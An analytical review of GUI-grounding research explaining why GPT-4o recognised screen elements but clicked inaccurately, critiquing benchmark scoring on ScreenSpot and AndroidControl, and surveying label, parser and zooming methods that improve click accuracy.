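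Scores also depend on what counts as a hit. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a baseline for OS-Atlas on several sets of web, desktop and phone tasks. Because those datasets do not always include the target's outline, they accepted any click within 14% of the screen's width from the recorded position. By that measure, GPT-4o's grounding score was 45.0% and 42.8% on two sets of web tasks and 63.3% on desktop tasks, where the larger OS-Atlas model scored 62.9%.

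Those numbers are compatible with 18.3% because a 14% radius is large. On a screen 1920 pixels wide, it is 269 pixels. A circle of that radius covers about 227,000 pixels, or 11% of a 1920 by 1080 screen, more than five times the share that an average ScreenSpot target takes up. GPT-4o often clicked near the target, but on a screen full of buttons, a click 200 pixels from the right one usually presses something else.

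### The zeros on phone screens

The strangest results in the comparison come from two sets of phone tasks, AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey. AndroidControl contains recordings of people carrying out about 15,000 tasks in 833 Android apps. In the low-level version of the test, the model gets an instruction for each step, such as "set the hours to 6", while in the high-level version it gets only the overall goal. GUI Odyssey has longer tasks that move between apps.

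Qin and colleagues list a grounding score of 0.0 for both Claude and GPT-4o on all of them. They say that they followed the settings and metrics of Wu and colleagues, who had already published quite different figures for GPT-4o:

| Test and model | Right kind of action | Grounding | Whole step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl, low-level | | | |
| Claude (Qin and colleagues) | 74.3 | 0.0 | 19.4 |
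| GPT-4o (Qin and colleagues) | 74.3 | 0.0 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o (Wu and colleagues) | 74.3 | 38.7 | 28.4 |
| AndroidControl, high-level | | | |
| Claude (Qin and colleagues) | 63.7 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o (Qin and colleagues) | 66.3 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o (Wu and colleagues) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 21.2 |
| GUI Odyssey | | | |
| Claude (Qin and colleagues) | 60.9 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o (Qin and colleagues) | 34.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
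| GPT-4o (Wu and colleagues) | 37.5 | 14.2 | 5.4 |

Qin and colleagues accept the zeros as accurate and conclude that Claude's skill with graphical interfaces had not transferred well from websites to phones.

The score of 0.0 is hard to believe, mainly because of the scoring rule. On a phone screen 1080 pixels wide and 2400 pixels tall, the permitted 14% is a circle with a radius of about 151 pixels, which covers nearly 3% of the screen. A program that tapped at random would therefore score 2 or 3%. A model with poor aim should do at least that well, so poor aim does not explain a score of 0.0 over thousands of steps.

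Other results contradict the zeros too. GPT-4o hit 20.2% of text targets and 24.9% of icon targets on ScreenSpot's phone screens, under a much stricter rule. Claude has no published breakdown, but 502 of the 1,272 ScreenSpot items are phone screens. Even if Claude had hit every desktop and web target, it would have needed about half of the phone targets to reach its overall score of 83.0%. In the same paper, Qin and colleagues report that Claude completed 27.9% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, which tests models on a live simulated phone, and that result would be very unlikely if Claude never tapped the right place.

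A copying error probably explains why the low-level rows for Claude and GPT-4o are identical in all three columns. Wu and colleagues count 7,708 steps in the AndroidControl test, so a tenth of a point is about eight steps. To match by chance, two unrelated models would have to score within about eight steps of each other both on choosing the kind of action and on getting the whole step right. The shared score of 74.3 also matches GPT-4o's score in Wu and colleagues' table. If one row was pasted over the other, the surviving row is presumably GPT-4o's, and Claude's low-level result has been lost.

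Qin and colleagues did copy other rows of this table from Wu and colleagues. The scores for SeeClick, OS-Atlas and two further models match the earlier paper apart from rounding. GPT-4o's scores match in only that one column, and the rest may come from a new run or from an earlier draft with different numbers.

Copying doesn't explain the zeros. Claude and GPT-4o score differently on action type in the high-level tasks and GUI Odyssey, yet their grounding scores are still 0.0 everywhere. A grader that failed to read the models' answers would explain the zeros better. The whole-step scores are consistent with this. If the grader rejected every click, only steps such as typing, scrolling or going back could succeed, and the score would be low but above zero.

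This could happen in several ways. OS-Atlas writes its clicks in a fixed pattern, with the coordinates inside double square brackets between special markers. A grader built to read this pattern would find no coordinates in an answer that used ordinary parentheses. A grader built to read fractions between 0 and 1 would reject any answer in pixels. The click action in Claude's own computer tool had no coordinates at that time, so a program that searched it for a position would never have found one. That last explanation would not cover GPT-4o, which had no such tool, so if there was a single cause, it was something more general.

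Real weakness may still partly explain the low scores. GPT-4o got only 14.2% on GUI Odyssey in Wu and colleagues' run, despite the generous circle. Anthropic had built Claude's tool around a desktop mouse and keyboard, so Claude could plausibly be weaker on a phone, but the zeros are not evidence of this. Wu and colleagues' results are the better guide to GPT-4o's tapping on these tasks, and there is no usable figure for Claude.

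### Who was doing the measuring

Most of these numbers come from researchers presenting a competing model. Gou and colleagues presented UGround, Wu and colleagues OS-Atlas, Hui and colleagues WinClick, and Qin and colleagues UI-TARS. The 83.0 may come from another such group, the CogAgent team. Even Li and colleagues, who made a test, published it with a search method that looks more impressive when ordinary models score badly.

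None of this requires dishonesty. Researchers spend months getting the best out of their own model and perhaps an afternoon on each of the others. If GPT-4o returns its coordinates in an unexpected form, they have little incentive to find out why. A paper on a new grounding model also leads readers to expect low scores from well-known commercial models, so an error that lowers those scores is less likely to be noticed. A prominent paper published the AndroidControl zeros with an explanation attached.

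Some of the comparisons are also uneven. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that UI-TARS had training data corresponding to Multimodal-Mind2Web, AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey. The OS-Atlas scores they copied for AndroidControl come from a version that Wu and colleagues had trained further for such tasks. That version got 85.2% of low-level steps completely right, against 50.9% for OS-Atlas without the extra training. Comparing GPT-4o's 19.4% with the higher score exaggerates how far GPT-4o trailed the specialist models.

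A new test can also favour its makers. On WinSpot, the Windows test that Hui and colleagues published with WinClick, their best model scored 56.2%. SeeClick, which had hit 72.2% of the desktop text targets in ScreenSpot, scored 15.7%, slightly below GPT-4o's 16.5%. WinClick was built for Windows and may simply be better at it, but Hui and colleagues also chose the programs, screens and instructions on which the other models did poorly.

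This kind of bias mostly affects the gap between a team's own model and everyone else's. Claude and GPT-4o were both outside models in these papers, and Qin and colleagues had no obvious reason to favor one over the other. If anything, Claude's result was the less convenient one for them, since it scored 83.0 and their smallest UI-TARS model scored 82.3.

Testers could still have put unequal effort into the two models. Claude came with a ready-made tool and instructions for pointing, and GPT-4o had neither. If whoever measured the 83.0 used Anthropic's tool, while Gou and colleagues asked GPT-4o for coordinates in an ordinary prompt, the scores partly compare a ready-made tool with an improvised prompt.

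We can put a rough limit on how much this matters. The highest score reported for GPT-4o on any group of ScreenSpot targets is 35.5%, which Hui and colleagues found for desktop text. If a better harness had raised GPT-4o to that level on every group, including web icons, where it had scored 7.8%, Claude would still have been 47.5 points ahead.

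## Why could GPT-4o read a screen but not click on it?

GPT-4o could read a screen about as well as Claude could. Qin and colleagues give scores for both models on three reading tests, in which the answer is a piece of text or a choice from a list, not a point on the screen.

| Reading test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| VisualWebBench (web pages) | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| WebSRC (content and layout of web pages) | 87.7 | 90.4 |
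| ScreenQA-short (phone screens) | 82.3 | 83.1 |

The largest difference is 2.7 points, against 64.7 on ScreenSpot.

The Claude in this table is probably the June 2024 version, which predates the computer-use release. Qin and colleagues do not name a version, but they cite Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet announcement for these scores and the October post on computer use for the clicking scores. If it is the June version, the table compares two models with no announced computer-use training, and their scores are about equal. The October version would probably have scored much the same, since it gained at most three points on other image tests.

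### Choosing a target and pointing at it

VisualWebBench has seven kinds of task, such as answering questions about a page, reading out its heading and predicting where a link leads. Two of the seven test a multiple-choice form of grounding. The model gets a screenshot with eight labelled boxes and has to name the one that matches a description of an element or, in the other task, an instruction such as "search for the hotels in NYC". Neither task requires the model to give coordinates. *VisualWebBench* (2024), the paper behind the test, explains that models of the time struggled to give them directly.

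The researchers also ran the same items without the boxes, so the model had to return a point. GPT-4o did not exist yet, but they tested its predecessor, GPT-4V, and the grounding model SeeClick.

| | GPT-4V | SeeClick |
|---|---|---|
| Element from a description: choosing among eight boxes | 67.5 | 9.9 |
| Element from a description: pointing | 1.5 | 70.0 |
| Element from an instruction: choosing among eight boxes | 75.7 | 1.9 |
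| Element from an instruction: pointing | 1.0 | 42.6 |

Random guessing would pick the right box 12.5% of the time. GPT-4V did far better than that but could hardly point to elements at all. SeeClick pointed well but picked the right box less often than guessing would, which the researchers attributed to its forgetting how to follow general instructions after its grounding training. Recognising the right element and giving its position are therefore separate skills.

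GPT-4o shows the same split on Multimodal-Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks. It chose the operation about as well as Claude but rarely chose the right element. A step succeeds only if both are right, so GPT-4o got 3.9% to 4.5% of steps right, against 47.7% to 56.4% for Claude.

### When GPT-4o describes and another model points

Gou and colleagues separated GPT-4o's ability to read a screen from its ability to click on it. They gave it each ScreenSpot screenshot with its instruction and asked it to describe the target. Their grounding model, UGround, then turned the description into a point. Accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 18.3% when GPT-4o gave the coordinates itself.

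Even without GPT-4o, UGround scored 73.3% working directly from the instructions, so GPT-4o's descriptions added about eight points. They helped most with icons on phones, where accuracy rose from 60.3% to 76.9%. If the instruction is just "close", a description that mentions an X in the corner of the window tells UGround which symbol to look for.

The same experiment with other grounding models gives a better idea of how good the descriptions were:

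| Grounding model | Alone | With GPT-4o's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | 53.4 | 52.3 |
| UGround | 73.3 | 81.4 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 77.7 | 81.5 |
| UGround-V1-7B | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| UGround-V1-72B | 89.4 | 84.5 |

The three V1 models use the same training data as UGround but start from a newer base model. SeeClick gained nothing from GPT-4o, perhaps because its training data contained fewer kinds of description. UGround's training data deliberately mixed descriptions of an element's appearance, position and function.

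GPT-4o slightly lowered the scores of the two largest models. They could interpret the original instructions better than GPT-4o could rephrase them, and when it described the wrong element, they pointed to the wrong place. The scores in the right-hand column level off at about 84%, even as the models get better at pointing. That suggests GPT-4o's descriptions were good enough to find the target in roughly 84% of cases, and some of the remaining failures must come from faulty test items. So GPT-4o could identify the element more than four times as often as it could click on it.

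On the web tasks in Multimodal-Mind2Web, GPT-4o's element accuracy similarly rose from under 6% to between 46% and 48% when UGround did the pointing. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where GPT-4o hit only 0.8% of targets, Li and colleagues successfully used it to choose which part of the screen another model should search.

### How far off were GPT-4o's clicks?

GPT-4o's scores were low, but they beat random clicking by a similar factor on both tests. Dividing each score by the average share of the screen that a target covers gives:

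- ScreenSpot: 18.3 ÷ 2.01 ≈ 9
- ScreenSpot-Pro: 0.8 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 11

GPT-4o's aim was roughly as useful as knowing which cell of a three-by-three grid held the target, for both large and tiny targets. Suppose it always found the right region of the screen and then clicked at random inside it. To do nine times better than chance, it would need a region covering a ninth of the screen (11%), or about 640 by 360 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 display. The ScreenSpot-Pro result implies a region of about 9%.

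The real errors were less regular. Wu and colleagues allowed a circle of about that size around each target, but GPT-4o often missed even the circle, so some of its clicks were close and others were in the wrong part of the screen.

Random clicking is also a fairly weak baseline, because screens have predictable layouts and a model can learn to favor certain positions. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tests models with pairs of opposite instructions for the same screenshot, such as clicking the element above or below a "replace" control. In that example, Claude Opus and GPT-5 returned almost the same point for both instructions, near (1180, 130), so they got one right by luck. On another screenshot, all four models tested clicked in the top toolbar regardless of the instruction. The open model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision gave a constant or near-corner coordinate on about 42% of items. Some of GPT-4o's advantage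 over chance may have come from favoring certain positions, but that can't explain why its descriptions were so good.

### From image patches to written numbers

Published research on open models suggests how a model can recognise a button and still misplace it. In these models, a vision encoder processes the image, an adapter converts the result into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Information about the button's position can get lost at several points in this process.

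First, the encoder shrinks the image and cuts it into square patches. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) describes how this works in the open model LLaVA-1.5. The model pads each image to a square, reduces it to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches. For a 1920 by 1080 screenshot, each patch covers an 80-pixel square of the original. The average ScreenSpot-Pro target, about 38 pixels a side on such a screen, would cover less than a quarter of one patch's area.

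Newer models keep more detail by adding enlarged tiles of the image, but the tiles may help less with locating objects than one would expect. InternVL-3.5 combines such tiles with a coarse thumbnail of the whole picture, and it got most of its information about where things were from the thumbnail. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed an object from the thumbnail's data, accuracy at locating it fell by 36.4 points, compared with 9.7 points when they removed it from the tiles' data.

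Each patch then becomes a token, the unit in which a language model takes in and produces information. The model receives the tokens as one long sequence, row after row, without explicit pixel coordinates such as 1,040 for the start of a patch. Position is encoded only indirectly. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways of doing this. Some encoders add a learned position signal to every patch at the start. Others make the exchange of information between two patches depend on how many rows and columns separate them.

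A model can name what is in a picture with hardly any information about where things are. Schaumlöffel and colleagues showed this by shuffling all the image tokens before they reached the language model, which scrambled the layout but kept the content. InternVL-3.5's accuracy at drawing a box around an object fell from 72.6% to 4.7%, while its accuracy at naming objects fell only from 83.3% to 81.2%. The smaller LLaVA model got slightly better at naming. They also found that the two tasks relied mostly on different attention heads, the components that control which tokens a model draws on at each step. The tests used photographs of everyday objects, and shuffling might do more harm on a screen full of similar buttons. Still, the result suggests that training a model to say what an image contains does little to make it track where things are.

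Finally, the model has to write the position as text, for example "x=523, y=217". *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats this step as the core of the problem. The model must learn to convert position signals into digits without being given an explicit rule, and what it learns at one screen size tends to fail at another. Ordinary language-model training makes this harder because it treats numbers as words. If the right answer is 523, then 522 and 923 both count as wrong, although 522 would hit the button and 923 would land 400 pixels away. The Phi-Ground team changed its training to take numerical distance into account.

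Wang and colleagues' remedy is to insert extra tokens that work like the marks on a ruler. Each token contains a pixel value, such as 224, and carries the same position signal as the patch that starts there. The model can look up the nearest marker and add a small offset instead of producing the whole number from scratch. The offset stays within the same limit however large the screen is. After further training with these markers, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 31.1% to 37.2%. This is a useful gain, but the model still missed most targets, so the conversion to digits can't be the only difficulty on this test.

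### What ordinary training leaves out

A model learns to write coordinates only if its training examples include them. Captions and questions about images rarely do. Some models are trained to locate objects in photographs, but *Harnessing Webpage UIs for Text-Rich Visual Understanding* (2024) found that this skill did not carry over to screens. LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 84.8% at finding objects in photographs from a description but 2.8% on ScreenSpot.

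The researchers then built a training set of 7.3 million examples from web pages, about 3 million of which involved locating something. A general model they had trained without this data scored 1.3% on ScreenSpot. A model built on the same language model and trained with the data scored 55.2%, and also did slightly better on photographs.

Part of that jump may come from the model learning to answer in the expected form. Several of the untrained models scored below the 2% that random clicks would get, which suggests unusable answers or strict grading as well as bad aim. The training set also included questions, captions and text to read aloud. Even so, a model with ordinary image training had most of what it needed, and training on web examples was enough to make it useful on ScreenSpot's phone and desktop screens too.

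### Position information that never reaches the answer

If a model mainly lacks the ability to write positions down, there should be signs inside it that it has located things it cannot give coordinates for. Researchers have found such signs in open models.

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the coordinates of coloured shapes on simple scatter plots. The models often got them wrong, especially on crowded plots. The researchers then used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one fact from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover the correct coordinates from the vision encoder even when the model's written answer was wrong. The researchers conclude that the fault lies in the handoff from vision to language, but acknowledge that a probe can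 pick up information the model never uses. The plots also had only whole-number positions from 0 to 8, so the probes needed far less precision than a mouse click does.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs*, looked for the same thing on screenshots. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each image patch while processing the instruction, and checked whether the most heavily weighted spot fell inside the target. For Google's open model Gemma-3-12B on ScreenSpot, the results were:

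| How the position was obtained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Coordinates the model wrote | 9.6% |
| Attention peak in one fixed layer | 29.0% |
| Attention peak in at least one layer | 47.6% |

The last figure is too generous, because it counts a success if any layer finds the target. SigLip, a small image-matching model that cannot write answers, reached 24.9% by that method but 2.1% with a fixed layer, which is about chance. The 29.0% is more convincing. The researchers chose the layer that suited each model, but the score is still three times what Gemma achieved with written answers. On ScreenSpot-Pro, attention in the fixed layer found 0.4% of targets. Shrinking the image may erase the position of a tiny icon, so that no layer could recover it.

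Other researchers have built grounding models that don't write the click position as numbers. Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-AIMA*, add one special token after the screenshot and the instruction, and train the model so that this token's attention falls on the patches covering the target, with most weight near the centre. A program then takes the click position from the attention map. Their small model scored 92.1% on ScreenSpot-v2 after training on about 101,000 screenshots, compared with 1.3 million for UGround. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that light training can bring out an ability the model already has. But their method also gives the model an easier way to answer, so the smaller training set does not by itself show how much the model could locate beforehand.

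### How much of this applies to GPT-4o?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's design in any detail, and outsiders cannot inspect its attention or attach probes to it. The models in these experiments are open, and most have between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Applying the findings to GPT-4o is therefore an inference from its behaviour. GPT-4o read screens and described targets well, and it clicked in roughly the right area, as one would expect from a model that recognises elements but has had little practice in writing their coordinates.

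Li, Shao and colleagues provide some evidence against a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o located things correctly but gave the answer on the wrong scale, for instance in pixels of a shrunken copy of the image. If that were the problem, a better prompt would fix most of the errors. With their plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 20.8% on ScreenSpot, close to Gou and colleagues' 18.3%. Stating the image's width and height and covering it with dots labelled with their coordinates raised the score only to 24.6%.

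In the same experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the plain prompt scored 24.0% on ScreenSpot and 1.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, almost the same as GPT-4o and far below the 83.0% and 17.1% that Qin and colleagues list. Li, Shao and colleagues do not say which version they used. If it was the June model, the two sets of scores are close to a before-and-after test of Anthropic's training. Claude would have started level with GPT-4o in both reading and clicking, and only its clicking would have changed much by October. If it was the October model, the plain prompt lowered its ScreenSpot score by about 59 points. That is possible too, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11.7% on ScreenSpot-v2 in the same set-up but over 96% on phone screenshots in GUIGuard-Bench. Running both versions of Claude with the same prompt would have shown which explanation is right.

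## Can GPT-4o be made to click accurately without retraining?

Better prompts raised GPT-4o's score on ScreenSpot by only a few points. Much larger gains came from methods in which the model picks an element from a set of candidates or names an area to search, and other software supplies the coordinates. Researchers developed the earliest of these methods for GPT-4V, GPT-4o's predecessor, so some results below are for that model.

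### Numbered labels and lists

In Set-of-Mark prompting, a segmentation model divides an image into regions, a program draws a number on each region, and the prompted model answers with a number. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* because GPT-4V could hardly give accurate coordinates even for a dog in a photograph. The program labels the smallest regions first and puts each number as far as possible from the region's edges, or just beside the region if the number doesn't fit. GPT-4V needed no training for this, and with the labels it beat a specialised model at picking out an object from a description on small samples of photographs.

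On a web page, the candidates can come from the page's code, which lists every element. Zheng and colleagues took them from there in their version of element choice, which they call "grounding via textual choices". The pages in their tests average about 500 to 600 elements, too many to offer at once, so a small ranking model first picks the 50 most relevant to the task. GPT-4V describes its next action, then answers multiple-choice text questions that list the candidates and a "none of these" option. Element choice therefore needs the page code and a trained ranking model as well as the screenshot.

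Zheng and colleagues also drew Set-of-Mark labels on the screenshot for the same kind of candidates, taking the positions from the page code. On Multimodal-Mind2Web, GPT-4V chose the right element 42.3% of the time with element choice and 25.6% with Set-of-Mark, according to the averages Gou and colleagues give. The Set-of-Mark figure comes from only 90 tasks. Zheng and colleagues also compared the methods on equal samples of that size, counting a step as right only if both the element and the operation were correct:

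| How GPT-4V's plan became a click | Steps right (average of three samples) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4V gives the element's text and type, and a program searches the page code | 15.7% |
| Set-of-Mark labels | 19.3% |
| Element choice | 37.9% |
| A person finds the element GPT-4V described | 63.0% |

Element choice did about twice as well as labels but was still far behind a person. One reason is that pages often contain several identical elements, such as a column of "Schedule" buttons. These look the same in a text list, and GPT-4V tended to pick the first.

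### Why labels fail on dense pages

Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V had planned the right action but given the wrong label. In 54% of them, the target had no label, and GPT-4V made up a number instead of answering "NA". In the other 46%, it found the right element but gave the number of a different box, often a neighbouring one. This mistake is easy to make in a crowded toolbar, where a label can be as close to the next button as to its own. Labels can also cover parts of the screen that the model needs to read.

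*OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of crowding with 112 simple tasks on labelled screenshots from ScreenSpot. For each task, GPT-4V had to give the number of the element the task referred to.

| Labelled boxes on the screen | Labels only | Labels and text descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 91.3% | 100% |
| 10 to 40 | 69.2% | 94.9% |
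| More than 40 | 62.0% | 90.0% |

The descriptions, which give the text in each numbered box or briefly say what its icon does, removed most of the errors. Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V had trouble interpreting all the icons and choosing among them at the same time. That would also help explain why, in Zheng and colleagues' tests on web pages, GPT-4V did better with a text list than with labels on the page.

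### Finding the boxes from the screenshot

Page code is not available for every program. OmniParser, which Lu and colleagues built at Microsoft, is a screen parser: it finds the elements in the screenshot itself. It adds three components:

- a detector that finds buttons and icons, which the researchers trained on 67,000 screenshots of web pages;
- a captioning model that describes what each icon does, trained on 7,000 examples that GPT-4o helped to write;
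- a text-recognition program.

OmniParser merges the results, numbers the boxes and gives GPT-4V both the labelled screenshot and the descriptions.

OmniParser raised GPT-4V's accuracy on ScreenSpot from 16.2% to 73.0%. With an off-the-shelf detector and no descriptions, GPT-4V scored 58.4%. Adding the descriptions raised this to 68.7%, and switching to OmniParser's own detector added the last 4.3 points. On a slightly cleaned version of Multimodal-Mind2Web, GPT-4V with OmniParser chose the right element about 43% of the time. This was roughly the same as with element choice, but OmniParser did not use the page code.

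OmniParser helped most with text targets. On phone screens, GPT-4V with OmniParser hit 93.9% of text targets but only 57.0% of icons. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4o at 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro by itself and 39.5% with a later version, OmniParser V2. The gap between text and icons was even larger on this test, which uses professional software: GPT-4o with OmniParser V2 hit 56.8% of text targets and 11.6% of icons. Text recognition works in AutoCAD much as it does anywhere else, but a detector trained on web pages may miss a small engineering icon, and GPT-4o can't choose an element that has no box.

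### Searching by zooming

With zooming, a model still points, but at a smaller piece of the screen. In Iterative Narrowing, one of several versions that Li and colleagues tested, a grounding model first guesses on the whole screenshot. A program then crops the image around that guess to half its width and height, and the model guesses again. Each crop makes the target's share of the image four times as large. After three crops, the average ScreenSpot-Pro target would cover about 4.5% of the image instead of 0.07%, a larger share than the average target covers in the original ScreenSpot.

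With OS-Atlas-7B, the larger OS-Atlas model, Iterative Narrowing raised accuracy from 18.9% to 31.9%. A version that splits the screen into four fixed quarters scored 31.0%. ReGround, which crops only once, did better than both at 40.2%. All three depend on the first guess. If that guess is far off, the crop leaves out the target and later guesses can't find it. Each additional crop is another chance to lose the target, which may be why a single crop worked best.

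GPT-4o's aim was probably too poor for zooming alone to be enough. Li and colleagues used it to decide where to look instead. Their method, ScreenSeekeR, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives the screenshot and the instruction, and describes areas where the target is likely to be. It also names elements that probably sit near it. A "new" button, for example, is usually close to a "delete" button.
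2. OS-Atlas locates each of these areas and neighbours on the screenshot and returns boxes. A program enlarges the small boxes to make candidate areas.
3. The program scores each candidate area by how many of the boxes have their centres inside it, and how close they are to the middle. Where two areas overlap heavily, it drops the one with the lower score.
4. It crops the screenshot to the best area, and the search repeats on the crop.
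5. Once a crop is small enough (the limit is 1280 pixels), OS-Atlas looks for the target itself, and GPT-4o checks the answer. If GPT-4o rejects it, the search moves to the next candidate.

In step 3, a box whose centre lies inside a candidate area adds this amount to the area's score:

exp(−[(x′ − 0.5)² + (y′ − 0.5)²] / (2 × 0.3²))

Here x′ and y′ give the position of the box's centre within the area, on a scale from 0 to 1. A box in the exact middle adds 1, one at the midpoint of an edge adds about 0.25, and one in a corner adds about 0.06. Without this weighting, large areas would usually score highest because they contain more boxes, and the search would narrow slowly.

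Li and colleagues illustrate the method with the instruction "delete file or folder", on a screen with a file window open in front of a code editor. ReGround's first guess was too far from the target, and it ended up on a file tab in the editor. ScreenSeekeR narrowed its search to the file window, then to the window's toolbar, where it found the delete button.

ScreenSeekeR raised OS-Atlas-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 18.9% to 48.1% without further training. Accuracy on icons rose from 4.0% to 22.4%. ReGround, which uses a single well-sized crop and no GPT-4o, reached 40.2%, so GPT-4o's advice added about eight points. With only GPT-4o's first suggestion and no repeated search, accuracy fell to 41.9%. Leaving out the neighbouring elements lowered ScreenSeekeR's accuracy by less than two points.

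A later zooming method, DiMo-GUI, uses neither GPT-4o nor any other second model. *MHVF* (2026), which collects published results on ScreenSpot-Pro, lists it at 49.7% with OS-Atlas-7B. GPT-4o's knowledge of software was clearly useful in ScreenSeekeR, but better cropping could make up for its absence.

### Do current models still gain from zooming?

Much of the work in 2025 was on how to choose the crops. *Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding* (2025) introduced RegionFocus, which zooms in on relevant parts of the screen. *Zoom in, Click out* (2025) reports a score of 32.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro for RegionFocus with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scores 26.8% alone. The paper's own method, ZoomClick, reached 44.0% with the same model and no training.

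*GUI-Spotlight* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to zoom in themselves, using tools that crop a rectangle, take a quarter of the image or find a patch of a given colour. Training on about 18,500 examples raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 38.7% to 52.8%. Before training, the model could make almost no use of these tools over several turns. The same training brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B to only 38.7%, less than ZoomClick achieved without any training. So a model may need training to use zoom tools well, but a fixed zooming procedure can sometimes be more accurate.

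By 2026, general models could click much more accurately on their own, and many of them still gained a lot from zooming. In GUI-Lens, the general model chooses each crop, checks whether the target is in it, and goes back to the full screen if not. It also gets a list of text and elements with their coordinates from a text-recognition program and a detector. Fu and colleagues report these results on ScreenSpot-Pro:

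| Model | Direct click | With GUI-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 87.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.4% | 82.3% |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 45.9% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.5% | 69.5% |

The models received images of different sizes, so the first column doesn't show which one has the best aim. The service the researchers used to run Claude shrank every screenshot to at most 2,000 pixels on its longer side. GPT-5.5 could receive images of up to 10.24 million pixels, more than a 3840 by 2160 screen contains, while Gemma could receive only about 0.65 million. Some of the gains for Claude and Gemma therefore come from restoring detail lost in the shrinking.

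Tiny targets remain difficult even with a large image allowance. In a further test of eight models, direct clicks succeeded on 7% of targets smaller than half an image patch, compared with about 60% of targets that filled at least one patch. The newer GPT-6.1-Sol missed a 23-pixel "Chip planner" icon in all three attempts, but hit it all three times after the researchers enlarged the screenshot by 50%. Fu and colleagues estimate that the benefit of zooming fades as a model's direct accuracy approaches 80%.

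Zooming helps less on ordinary screens and can lower accuracy. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) reports its largest improvements on ScreenSpot-Pro and its smallest on ScreenSpot-v2. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) reports that its model scores 91.6% on ScreenSpot-v2 when it zooms every time and 94.5% when it zooms only under certain conditions. Cropping removes the target's surroundings, which are sometimes needed to identify it, as when a screen has several identical buttons.

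In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how much zooming is enough. They used the answer key to centre every crop on the target, so that badly chosen crops could not affect the result. Suitable crops corrected 24.1% of the errors that open models had made on the full screen and made 1.3% of their correct answers wrong. In the typical corrected case, the target had to fill only 0.32% of the crop. Cropping the screen to half its width and height brings an average ScreenSpot-Pro target close to that size. Most of the errors remained even with the crops centred on the target, so something other than small targets must have caused many of them.

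Newer methods also try to catch bad crops. *AdaGround* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) matches the zoom to the model's estimate of the target's size, then marks the proposed click on the image and has the model check whether it is right. This added 7.4 to 20.6 points to the scores of Qwen3-VL models on ScreenSpot-Pro and another desktop test, OSWorld-G.

### Whose score is it?

GPT-4o can therefore be part of a system that clicks fairly accurately, without any change to the model. GPT-4o supplies knowledge of software, such as what a delete button looks like and which window it belongs in, and the added part supplies the precision. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GPT-4o scored 0.8% alone, 39.5% with OmniParser V2, and 48.1% as the planner for OS-Atlas-7B, which fits this division of labour.

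None of the combined scores is GPT-4o's zero-shot score, because OS-Atlas and OmniParser's detector were trained to find things on screens, even if GPT-4o was not. Fu and colleagues therefore list GPT-4o with OmniParser V2 among the methods that involve training on GUI data. The same applies to the 81.4% that GPT-4o and UGround score together on ScreenSpot when GPT-4o describes the targets for UGround.

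The combined scores are also a poor basis for comparing GPT-4o with Claude. ScreenSeekeR's 48.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro is nearly three times the 17.1% listed for the October 2024 Claude, but Claude's score is listed without any such search system. Claude might have done just as well as GPT-4o in the planner's role.

Supplying a list of element positions helps newer models less. On a sample of 300 ScreenSpot-Pro items, GPT-5.5 scored 88.7% with the full GUI-Lens system. Removing the list lowered its score by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, while removing the crops lowered it by 10.4. GPT-5.5 can find the position itself if it gets a close enough view. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is worse at direct clicking, lost 14.0 points without the list and 61.7 without the crops.

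## Does accurate clicking get whole tasks done?

People using a computer-use agent want a finished document or a sent email, which usually takes many clicks and some typing. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of 369 such tasks on a live desktop. Help with clicking roughly tripled GPT-4o's score on the test, but the model still failed more than four in five tasks.

### How OSWorld marks a task

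The tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with everyday programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the email program Thunderbird. About a quarter of the tasks (101) need more than one program. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset to a saved state. Many tasks start partway through a piece of work, with files and windows already open.

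The agent works from screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels, and in the original experiments it had up to 15 steps. A script then checks the final state of the computer. For example, if the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks whether any are still stored in the browser.

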